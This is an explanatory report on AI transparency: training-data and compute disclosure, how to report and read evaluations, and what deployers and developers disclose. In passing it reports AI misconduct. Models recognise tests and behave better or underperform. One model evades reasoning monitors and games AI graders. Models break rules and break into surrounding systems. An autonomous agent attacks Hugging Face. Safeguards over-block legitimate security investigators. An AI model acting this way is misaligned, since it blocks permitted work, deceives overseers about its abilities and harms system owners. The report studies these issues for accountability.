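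These tests are better at detecting a source that was falsely listed than one that was left out. Suppose a developer lists 50 sources but never used one of them. An inspector can take documents from each of the 50 and look for signs that the model trained on them. If the developer instead leaves a source off the list, the inspector has to guess what it was from almost everything ever written or recorded. Developers also have more reason to omit a source than to invent one, because an omission can hide copyright infringement. Such an omission may come to light only if an employee, a data supplier or a court order reveals it.

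Authors can prepare for a test by marking their text before they publish it. Before publishing her next book online, the novelist could pick one of 1,000 random strings of letters and hide it in the text. A later model that had not trained on the book would have a one in 1,000 chance of assigning her string a higher probability than any of the other 999. The method gives her a precise result without the developer's cooperation, but it doesn't work for her earlier books, and a developer that cleans its data thoroughly may remove the string.

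Cryptography could provide stronger evidence. As in the visa lottery described earlier, a developer would publish a digital fingerprint of its dataset before training and later prove that every step of training used only those data. Shen and colleagues treat this as a direction for research because the methods are not yet efficient enough for large models. Changing a single word changes the whole fingerprint, so fingerprints cannot show that two slightly different copies are of the same book. Pay and consent leave no trace in a model, so if a developer misreported what it paid the people who labelled its data, the workers would have to complain.

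### Computing power

Developers measure the computing power behind a model by counting the arithmetic operations in its training. For the pre-training of a language model, engineers often use this estimate:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of text fragments

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations. This figure helps outsiders estimate the model's energy use and, roughly, its ability. It also has legal consequences. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers, uses a threshold of 10^26.

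Outsiders usually have to estimate the total number of training operations from a developer's hardware. If 100,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second and use 40% of that capacity for useful work, they perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. If the training run lasted only 10 days, or used only a third of the chips, that estimate would be about three times too high.

Such errors seem to be common. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed in December that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. It also said that public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the total includes post-training. A reply there points out that the largest models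 could still exceed 10^26, because the statement covers only "most" models. Kaplan gave no figures for individual models, so a regulator could not use the statement to decide which ones cross a threshold.

The disclosure is still important because it suggests that a law based only on 10^26 operations could miss very capable models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish drew that conclusion, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June, although this would probably bring more Claude models under regulation. Lawmakers had been setting thresholds without the compute figures they needed to judge them, which the companies already had.

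Other companies now disclose less than they did. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used 6 × 10^23 operations and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity to train its flagship model. Wan and colleagues report that the company published neither figure in 2025, even though it was one of the Index's three highest scorers.

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published a different measure, pre-training loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's figures in November 2026 and suggested that developers use them to set limits they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's figures, but noted that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. A limit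 on loss alone would therefore not account for much of what makes recent models capable. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds a third kind of figure, how the company divides its computing power between activities, which Anthropic promises outside evaluators will verify.

### Open weights without open training

People often call a model "open source" when its developer has released only the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed 16 notable open releases and found that none included the "data recipe" that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Next to this finding, the report prints the Initiative's ten older criteria for software, which do not mention training data. The requirement comes from the Initiative's 2024 definition of open source AI, under which developers must give enough detail about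 the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Anyone can download the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, but Shen and colleagues observe that outsiders know little about what data made it so good at mathematics and programming. In the 2025 Index, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30 points despite releasing the weights of their flagship models, while IBM and AI21 Labs, which also release weights, averaged 81.

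Released weights make claims about training data easier to test. Membership inference requires the probability that the model assigns to each fragment of a text. A chat window does not show these probabilities, but anyone with the weights can calculate them. The inspector still has to work out which texts to test. A full release is possible, at least for a publicly funded developer. Mozilla reports that a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. A company that trains on licensed data may be unable to do the same if its licences forbid it to share the data.

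### What secrecy protects

Developers' fears of losing trade secrets and of facing lawsuits, mentioned earlier, are justified for some items much more than for others.

The total number of operations used in training reveals little about how to build a model and gives authors no grounds to sue. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's figures put the company at a competitive disadvantage, but considered the issue too important to keep them secret. The case for disclosing data workers' pay and conditions is even stronger, because this information contains few technical secrets and nobody can infer it from the model.

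Whether developers should name their data sources is harder to judge. xAI argues that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial account. This is plausible for an obscure archive or a specially commissioned set of problems, but less so for well-known websites that every large developer already visits. A developer's advantage probably comes mainly from how much of each kind of data it uses and how it filters that data. Developers could reasonably give those details to a regulator in confidence, especially when they concern dangerous knowledge. SB 53 already lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, but AB 2013 has no such exemption.

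Fear of lawsuits is a weaker justification for secrecy. Courts cannot decide whether a developer used a book lawfully if nobody can find out that it used the book. But that fear does explain the vague postings. A developer that names its sources may invite a claim like the one that cost Anthropic $1.5 billion, while one that publishes a vague summary risks a penalty of perhaps as little as $2,500. Shen and colleagues suggest that some developers may rationally choose to break the disclosure law. A larger penalty would make that choice less attractive, and an equal duty on all developers would at least stop the most candid one from attracting all the lawsuits.

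Membership queries would expose developers to the most legal claims. A rival could also reconstruct the list of sources by sending millions of queries, although limiting the number of queries or allowing only rights holders to ask about a work would make this difficult. Publishing the full dataset has a more basic problem, because it would distribute the same copyrighted books and personal details that the disclosure was supposed to protect. In the copyright case *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a US court allowed the authors' side to inspect the company's training data. This gave them the access they needed without publishing the data, but only after they sued.

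## What to disclose about evaluation

People can rarely tell how a model behaves from facts about its training, so buyers and regulators also need test results. Developers publish many, mostly in model cards and system cards, but often leave out the details readers need to interpret them.

### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell and eight co-authors proposed the model card in 2019 as a one- to two-page record that states a model's intended uses and gives its error rates separately for different groups of people. One of their examples was a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. Readers could use the card to check whether the program worked as well for older men as for young women.

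This format suits a model with a single use. A chatbot has no fixed list of uses, and its behaviour depends on more than the model, so some developers began to document the whole product. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) treats the model card as one part of a system card and counts 22 system cards from Meta, many of them for the systems that rank posts on Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI publishes system cards for its leading models, while Google still calls its main documents model cards. The names don't reliably indicate what the documents contain, and researchers often call both kinds "model reports".

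Companies now use these reports to support claims about how dangerous a model is, for example that it would give little help to someone building a biological weapon. A reader who doubts such a claim needs to be able to examine the test behind it.

### What a reader needs to know about a score

Under the hacking requirement described earlier, a developer reports that its model completed 60 of 200 tasks, below the limit of 80. The table uses invented figures to show what else a good report would contain.

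| Item | A good entry | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | The model cannot break into a small company's network without expert help | The tasks may have little to do with the danger |
| Model version | The version on sale, completed on 3 March | The developer may have tested an earlier, weaker version |
| Safeguards | 60 tasks with safeguards on, 95 with them off | Filters may hide an ability that criminals could unlock |
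| Tools and attempts | A command line, web access and one attempt at each task | A model with better tools or more attempts might do much better |
| Score and uncertainty | 30%, with a likely range of 24% to 36% | Readers may mistake luck for a real difference |
| Human baseline | Professionals with the same tools completed 110 tasks | Nobody can tell whether 60 is a lot |
| Threshold for action | No release above 80 tasks with safeguards on, a limit set before the test | The developer can decide afterwards that any result is acceptable |
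| Overlap with training data | The model had seen 12 tasks before, and completed 52 of the other 188 | Memory may pass for skill |
| Who ran the test | The developer, with an outside evaluator repeating 40 tasks | Readers may think a company's own test was independent |

Most of these items also appear in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria apply to tests of knowledge relevant to chemical and biological weapons. Some are less obvious, such as reporting how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed about them. This information is useful because evaluators often work under intense time pressure.

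The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion by perfectly describing a bad test, though readers could at least see that the test was bad. Some details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave those out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body.

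Different readers also need different results. A business buying a chatbot mainly wants to know how the product behaves with its safeguards on. A regulator also needs the results with safeguards off, because people regularly find ways around filters and anyone can remove them from an open-weight model. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a developer who tests only the protected version may make a model look less dangerous than it is.

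### What a few attempts can show

Suppose that testers give a model 20 attempts at a dangerous task and it fails every time. It would be natural to conclude that the model cannot do the task, but 20 failures are weaker evidence than they seem. If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)^20. The highest value of p that would still produce this result 5% of the time is:

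(1 − p)^20 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

Statisticians call this a one-sided 95% upper bound. The testers can be reasonably confident that the success rate is not much above 14%, but a rate of 10% would be consistent with their results. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives roughly the same answer, here 15%. To bring the bound down to 1%, they would need 299 attempts without a success.

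Low success rates still matter because an attacker can try again. If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten is:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

If a model succeeds at a task in 5% of independent attempts, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. One developer could report that its model "succeeds 5% of the time" and another that its model "succeeds within ten attempts 40% of the time", and both could mean the same ability. Readers can convert one figure into the other only if they know how many attempts the model had.

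Both calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts do not affect each other, which is often only roughly true. A model may fail repeatedly for the same reason, so more attempts would help less than the formula implies. An attacker who learns from each failure may succeed more often than the formula implies.

Chance also affects comparisons between models. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. A model that answers half of them correctly has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so a ten-point gap between two models on such a test could easily be due to chance. Readers can calculate this margin only if the report gives the number of questions.

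### How test conditions change a score

ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the organisation ARC Prize, is a set of simple turn-based games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

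The two setups use different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a harness is the software around a model and determines which tools the model can use and what information carries over between requests. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries over only the notes a model saves. The adapted harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long conversations.

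ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives fuller results for the previous model. Testers ran that model at several levels of "reasoning effort", a setting for how much reasoning it does before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
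| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI could therefore have truthfully reported any of a dozen scores between 17.5% and 99.9% for the same model. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, less than the 62.7% run, which cost about $26,000.

Both columns are useful. ARC Prize argues that the standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the adapted one shows how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. A regulator worried about misuse should usually give more weight to the higher score, because criminals will use whichever setup works best. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, clearly labelled.

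A poor setup can make a model look much less capable than it is. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose low scores had puzzled the company. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had solved any level after the first. Once OpenAI turned on the two settings, its model solved all six levels. OpenAI had a commercial reason to investigate the low scores, but a developer has less reason to investigate low scores on a test of dangerous abilities, because they make release easier.

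The form of the questions can matter as much as the software. OpenAI's report on its o3 model included a multiple-choice test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, with one correct answer per question. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. The test's makers later ran both models on a harder version, which required every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that the easier version may have reached its ceiling. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this work.

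A human baseline needs the same care. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models on six tests related to chemical and biological weapons. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts and found that the model beat them on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. Matching experts is more alarming than improving on an earlier model, though one of the comparisons is rough because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

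For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and counted how many actions they needed to finish each level. On 96% of levels, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. ARC Prize also tried a setup in which the model could write and run its own programs, but warns against comparing those results directly with the human results, because the human players had no such tools.

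### An example from the UK government

In December, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had compromised the most difficult simulated company network it had built. The institute published the conditions along with the result. It had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and it cautions that the findings do not reflect performance in public products where the safeguards are active. It had not deliberately planted any weaknesses in the network. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains.

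GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The institute therefore wrote that both models had succeeded in "every completed run". The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

A model with a success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time, so after 12 successes the true rate under these conditions is very probably at least 78%. The conditions are a bigger source of doubt than the number of runs, because defenders might have stopped some of the attacks and the success count doesn't show how much the extra access helped.

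The setup error weakens the conclusion that the models could have compromised this network from an ordinary starting point. It weakens the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol less, provided that model had the same advantage. Readers can account for the error only because the institute disclosed it. A developer in the same position might have left it out, which is a good reason for a reporting rule to specifically require disclosure of departures from the planned test.

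### Questions the model has seen before

AI developers can accidentally test a model on questions it was trained on, because many tests are on the internet, where developers also collect training data. Researchers call the shared material train-test overlap.

Suppose a test has 200 questions and a model can answer half of the ones that are new to it. If 40 of the questions were in its training data and it has memorized the answers, it will get those 40 right along with 80 of the other 160, and score 60% instead of 50%. Another model that had never seen the test and could answer 55% of new questions would appear worse.

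In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues found that companies run a wide range of evaluations on their leading models but often disclose too little about their methods for outsiders to reproduce the results. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed train-test overlap, the extent to which test questions also appear in the training data. This is a serious omission because only the developer has all the training data and can search it for those questions.

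A useful disclosure would include how the developer searched the training data for test questions, what share of them it found, and what the model scored without them. The usual search finds long strings of words that appear in both the test and the training data but misses paraphrases, so the developer should describe the share as a minimum. Trade secrecy is a weak excuse for withholding this information, because a rival could learn almost nothing about a company's data from a statement that 6% of a public test was in it.

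Testers can also keep their questions secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organisation reports the best scores only on unpublished tasks, to reduce the risk that models have trained on them. The drawback is that readers cannot see the questions. For example, readers cannot tell from the description of Anthropic's 33 questions on biological weapons whether a model had to recall facts or make plans. As a sensible compromise, Reed and colleagues propose that the developer publish one sample question with any dangerous details removed.

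### Models that recognise a test

Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced the car's emissions until the test was over. Engineers designed it to do this, but an AI model may come to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, because it has learned what tests look like. Researchers call a model's recognition of a test "evaluation awareness".

Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, records more signs of evaluation awareness than before. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. This makes evaluation awareness harder to measure, because written reasoning is one of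 the main places developers look for it.

A model that recognises it is being tested may look safer than it is, because it may behave better than usual in a test of conduct or perform below its ability in a test of dangerous skills.

In a hypothetical evaluation of 1,000 simulated workplace tasks, a model breaks a rule 32 times, a rate of 3.2%. In 400 of the tasks, the model shows signs of recognising a test, and it breaks a rule in only two of them. In the other 600, it breaks a rule 30 times, or 5%. Customers give the model real work, so the 5% figure is probably a better guide to what they will see. But the difference may instead arise because the tasks that the model recognised were the most artificial ones, with less temptation to break a rule.

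To separate these explanations, a developer has to change the model's awareness of being tested without changing the task. Anthropic has done this for some models by suppressing the internal signals associated with recognising a test. A system card should therefore report how often the model appeared to recognise each test, how the developer detected this, and how much the model's behaviour changed when the developer suppressed those signals.

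Larger tests do not solve the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI says the model is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it behaves more as its developers intend. One piece of evidence is a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's coding agent. With so many tasks, a noticeable difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and tasks from real work are probably harder to recognise as tests than invented ones. But if the model did recognise the simulation, all the results could share the same error.

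Developers often use one AI model to grade another's answers, which creates a related difficulty. Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one blogger's impression, but if it is right, automated grades would overstate how well the model serves users. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to name the grading model and say whether they compared its grades with those of people or other graders.

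### How good are the reports?

Reed and colleagues carried out the most detailed assessment. They used the STREAM criteria to grade the sections on chemical and biological tests in three spring 2025 reports, which covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three researchers graded the reporting independently, then all three met to settle disagreements. They sent their judgements to the companies for comment before finalising them.

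Of 23 criteria, at least one report met eight in full for at least one test, and another eight in part. No report met the remaining seven. None included a sample question, a full account of how the testers tried to get the model's best performance, or a concrete statement of what results would have changed the company's conclusion. The quality of reporting also varied a good deal between tests. OpenAI met 11 of the 20 relevant criteria at least partly for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23, and Google at most 5 of 19.

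The companies could fix some of this by copying each other. On the virology test that all three used, Google alone gave the margin of error, but it left out the human scores that the other two gave. The missing statement about what would have changed the conclusion is harder to supply, because companies often weigh many results together. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal higher risk, which they could later revise if they gave reasons. That would leave room for judgement while making it harder to explain away a bad result.

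The study has limits. All three researchers had helped write the standard they applied. They also chose companies that were already among the most open, so the rest of the industry was probably worse. The study is also getting old, as Free Systems has since collected cards for eight later OpenAI models.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a database of about 102,000 public test results for 5,816 models for *Evaluation Cards*, a much larger but less detailed study. Of some 50,000 combinations of model, test and scoring method, 96.5% lacked at least one setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test. The temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, was missing in 93.9% of cases. For tests of AI agents, no result included the plan and limits that the agent had worked under.

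In 180 cases where developers and outsiders both reported results for the same model on the same test, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none. Some of this gap may come from the database, which draws on leaderboards, standard testing software and volunteers' contributions, and may lack settings that a company published only in a long system card. But a reader comparing models on a leaderboard would not see those settings either.

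The same study found that 98.2% of the pairs of models and tests had results from only one party, so scores are rarely confirmed by anyone else. Among 181 groups of results from more than one organisation, 94 contained scores that differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some of these differences must be chance, because the threshold does not vary with the size of the test. But if repeat measurements disagree this often, buyers should be wary of choosing between two models based on a difference of a few points when each developer measured its own score.

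A third study, *AI Transparency Atlas*, checked which topics appear in 100 model cards. More than 90% of the cards covered the technical categories, but often fewer than half covered the safety-critical ones. Because the study checked only whether a topic appeared, a vague sentence about safety could count as much as a careful experiment.

Published evidence on outside testing is also thin. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that system cards often mention third-party evaluators but give few details of what they did. It also cites analyses suggesting that the quality of reporting has declined, whereas Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Both could be right if a few companies are writing fuller reports while others write less.

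### Length and use

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra is about 28,000 words long, by Free Systems' count, and takes about two hours to read. The one or two pages that Mitchell and her co-authors proposed would take a few minutes. Someone choosing between five models would need more than a working day to read five cards as long as OpenAI's, and would then have to compare tests that the companies ran under different conditions.

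Much of the length has a purpose. Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards in detail, remarks that many things have to be in a card in case something goes wrong, even though they look exactly as one would expect, and he skips most of them. An investigator looking into an accident a year later might need those pages to find out what the developer knew when it released the model. Cutting the cards to two pages would remove most of that record.

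Developers could instead put a short standard summary in front of the full text. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template for this. Reuel and colleagues present the same record as a technical view for researchers and a summary for policymakers. The summary describes each gap in plain language, for example by noting that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model. In interviews with Reuel and colleagues, policymakers had said they had little time to piece together technical details.

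If developers design their own summaries, they can feature their best results and leave the unfavorable ones deep in the full document. A standard table makes this harder. A developer that never checked for train-test overlap would have to leave a cell blank or write "not measured". A reader could notice that in seconds, but could easily miss the same omission in a 28,000-word document.

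## What to disclose about deployment

A company can change the instructions, tools, filters and settings around a model without changing the model, so even a model report that described every test in full could mislead people about the product they use.

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, and started publishing its prompts. Documentation of the model itself would not have revealed the fault, which lay in the instructions.

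In 2026, OpenAI tested how readily a model would break into the surrounding computer systems during a hacking exercise. This tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT. A single figure for the model could therefore be wrong by a factor of 100 for some users.

A dispute before the US midterm elections concerned the same point. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated; for Claude, it was one in three. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR report, adds that 5.9% of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter,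 for example into missing a deadline.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because part of the test used the interface that other companies use to build products on Claude. The nonprofit said it got similar results on Claude's website. If Anthropic is right, the test exaggerated the errors that ordinary users see, but it may still show what a company building a voting app would get. Developers could prevent many such disputes by listing which safeguards are active in each place people can use the model.

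### What a buyer needs to know

Suppose a county election office wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about voting. The office needs to know which version of the model it would get, because tests of an earlier version may no longer apply. It also needs to see the vendor's instructions to the model, because it has to check instructions such as "send all questions about deadlines to the county's website." The vendor may call these instructions a trade secret, but users often manage to extract them in conversation.

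The office also needs the company's rules on permitted and prohibited uses, and some evidence that the company enforces them. Anthropic bars people from using Claude to run deceptive political campaigns, commit voter fraud or spread misleading information about voting. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.002% of them, or roughly five, contained requests that broke its election rules. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be half or double that, and the analysis could count only the violations that Anthropic's tools recognised.

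Figures on what people use an AI system for can show where to look for problems. In one week, about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app concerned elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts the share on Election Day at more than 5%, about ten times as high. It also reports that people were much more likely to ask Claude for help choosing in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. An election office could therefore test the chatbot on questions about local judges as well as famous candidates.

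Regulators need to know the scale of use to interpret incident counts. Fifty wrong deadlines in 5,000 answers is an error rate of 1%, but in five million answers it is 0.001%.

Companies rarely provide such figures. Wan and colleagues found that usage and impact were also among the four most opaque topics in the 2025 Index. Twelve of the 100 indicators cover these two topics, including how much people use the model, for what and in which countries, how use divides between consumers and businesses, and the five largest government contracts. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the most opaque topics, and suggest that governments consider intervening.

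Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because a list of business customers would help rivals and a conversation may contain private details. But a company can publish totals and percentages without exposing either. Developers of open-weight models cannot see what people do with a downloaded model, so only the deployers can supply most of the figures.

For each safeguard, a buyer needs to know how much harm it prevents and how much legitimate work it blocks. The second figure is easy to overlook. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. The models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests, so the company used an open-weight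 model on its own computers instead. A vendor that reports only how many attacks its filters stop does not tell buyers how much legitimate work they block.

### From vendor to public agency

Most public agencies buy their AI systems from vendors, and many vendors build on another company's model. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines how much information reaches the agency through the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, asks vendors to complete it. The researchers interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and scored 39 completed FactSheets with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology that runs from 1 (minimal disclosure) to 3 (substantive disclosure).

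Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 scoring 3. On training data, 22 scored only 1. One of these vendors wrote that its model was "trained by customer staff", and another mentioned "tens of thousands of images" without saying of what. Twenty-one FactSheets gave no performance results, although 18 of them mentioned a performance measure. None of the vendors that gave results had used a public dataset, so an agency could not compare their products.

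One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". As with the tests in model reports, this figure means little without the number of questions. If the vendor used only 20, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The agency would also need to know whether the questions resembled the ones its residents ask.

The interviews help explain the gaps. The coalition publishes FactSheets in a searchable register, and several vendors treated theirs as advertising. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Others feared that competitors would obtain their answers through public-records requests. Some vendors did not have the information because they had built on a model such as GPT-4, whose developer had not told them what was in the training data. Vendors must complete a FactSheet to join the coalition, but the coalition mainly checks that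 the form is complete, so they have much less reason to give good answers than to fill it in.

The study is small, its researchers worked closely with the coalition, and its scores, like those of the Index, do not measure whether disclosures were true. These limits do not weaken the main finding much, since a missing test result is easy to recognise. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that FactSheets work best for starting a conversation, and they advise the coalition not to base a quality certificate on them alone. One agency employee recalled a vendor that willingly gave imperfect answers because it trusted the agency not to use them as a "gotcha".

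The county election office could measure how often each vendor's chatbot gets a deadline wrong by writing 200 questions with known answers and giving the same questions to every product. It cannot learn this from conversation. The underlying model's developer should provide the facts about the model in a standard form that each vendor can attach, as some interviewees suggested for widely used models. Vendors could then concentrate on describing what they added.

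### Public registers of government algorithms

Residents cannot ask about an algorithm unless they know the government uses one, and even then asking may not help. Kuehnert and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent open-records requests to 42 US agencies and found that the agencies themselves lacked basic information, such as which inputs their systems used.

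The coalition's register contains what vendors write about their products. Under the UK government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies instead describe the tools they use. Each record lists the body responsible for a tool, what the tool does, how it affects decisions and what part people play in them. These records are more useful to someone like CK, the Austrian who was refused a phone contract, because they cover a particular use of a tool and identify someone to question.

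The UK government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021 and made it compulsory for central departments in 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in the public register in January 2025. Departments may have used few algorithms or may not have reported them, and the register alone cannot show which. An auditor could check by comparing the register with departments' software contracts.

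### Models that developers use themselves

Outsiders know least about internal deployment, which includes using models to write code, run experiments and help train later models. A faulty or compromised model used this way could distort safety research, introduce weaknesses into the company's software or corrupt its successor's training data.

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose four categories of disclosure for models that do such sensitive work. The proposal covers models that are also sold to the public, because the risk comes from the work and the access it requires.

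| Category | What the developer would disclose | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, their scores on tests of AI research skills, and their share of internal computing | Outsiders can notice a sudden advance before a product launch | Rivals may learn research plans and speed up their own work |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews | Outsiders can judge how much damage a fault might do | Rivals may learn working methods, and heavy reliance on AI may attract criticism |
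| Safety mitigations | How the developer monitors the models, and what happened when it tried to defeat its own safeguards | Outside experts can find weaknesses | Attackers or a misbehaving model may learn how to evade the monitoring |
| Governance | Who has access, which uses the developer prohibits, how staff report problems and what the developer will do about alarming behaviour | Outsiders can judge the risk of misuse by insiders and whether the company is ready to respond | A developer may avoid looking for problems it would have to disclose, or cite a rival's weaker rules as an excuse |

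Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can manage most of these risks by publishing a summary and giving sensitive details only to regulators or trusted evaluators. A developer could tell a regulator immediately that a new internal model exists, and tell the public after a short delay. They accept that a regulator may dislike what it reads, even when the information is kept confidential. That possibility is a disadvantage for the company, but it is also much of the reason to inform the regulator.

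Companies already publish some of this information. Anthropic disclosed that it stress-tested Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before using it widely inside the company, and that its staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from the model. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents. But each company chose what to reveal, so outsiders cannot easily compare the disclosures.

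For developers unwilling to disclose everything, Charnock and colleagues suggest starting with four items:

- which alarming behaviours the developer monitors and how it plans to respond,
- how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones,
- what safeguards are in place, and
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

The last item is the most promising because it requires a number that an outsider with access could check. The "how" is essential, since a person who approves 500 changes a day is hardly reviewing them. The question about safeguards is weaker because it is open-ended, and the FactSheets suggest that companies answer such questions with reassuring descriptions. A developer should also have to report how often each safeguard failed in testing.

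System cards are a convenient place for these disclosures, but developers usually publish them only when they release a model, and internal use continues between releases. Charnock and colleagues therefore prefer a separate report at least every 90 days. California already has confidential reporting of this kind. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains how frontier developers submit periodic summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The statute (text on Counsel Stack) exempts these reports from public-records requests, so the public still depends on what companies disclose voluntarily.

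Outsiders cannot easily verify a developer's report on internal use. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. But even an honest report can be wrong if the developer does not know what its models are doing, as OpenAI found in the summer of 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but not which company's model the agent ran on. It had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data.

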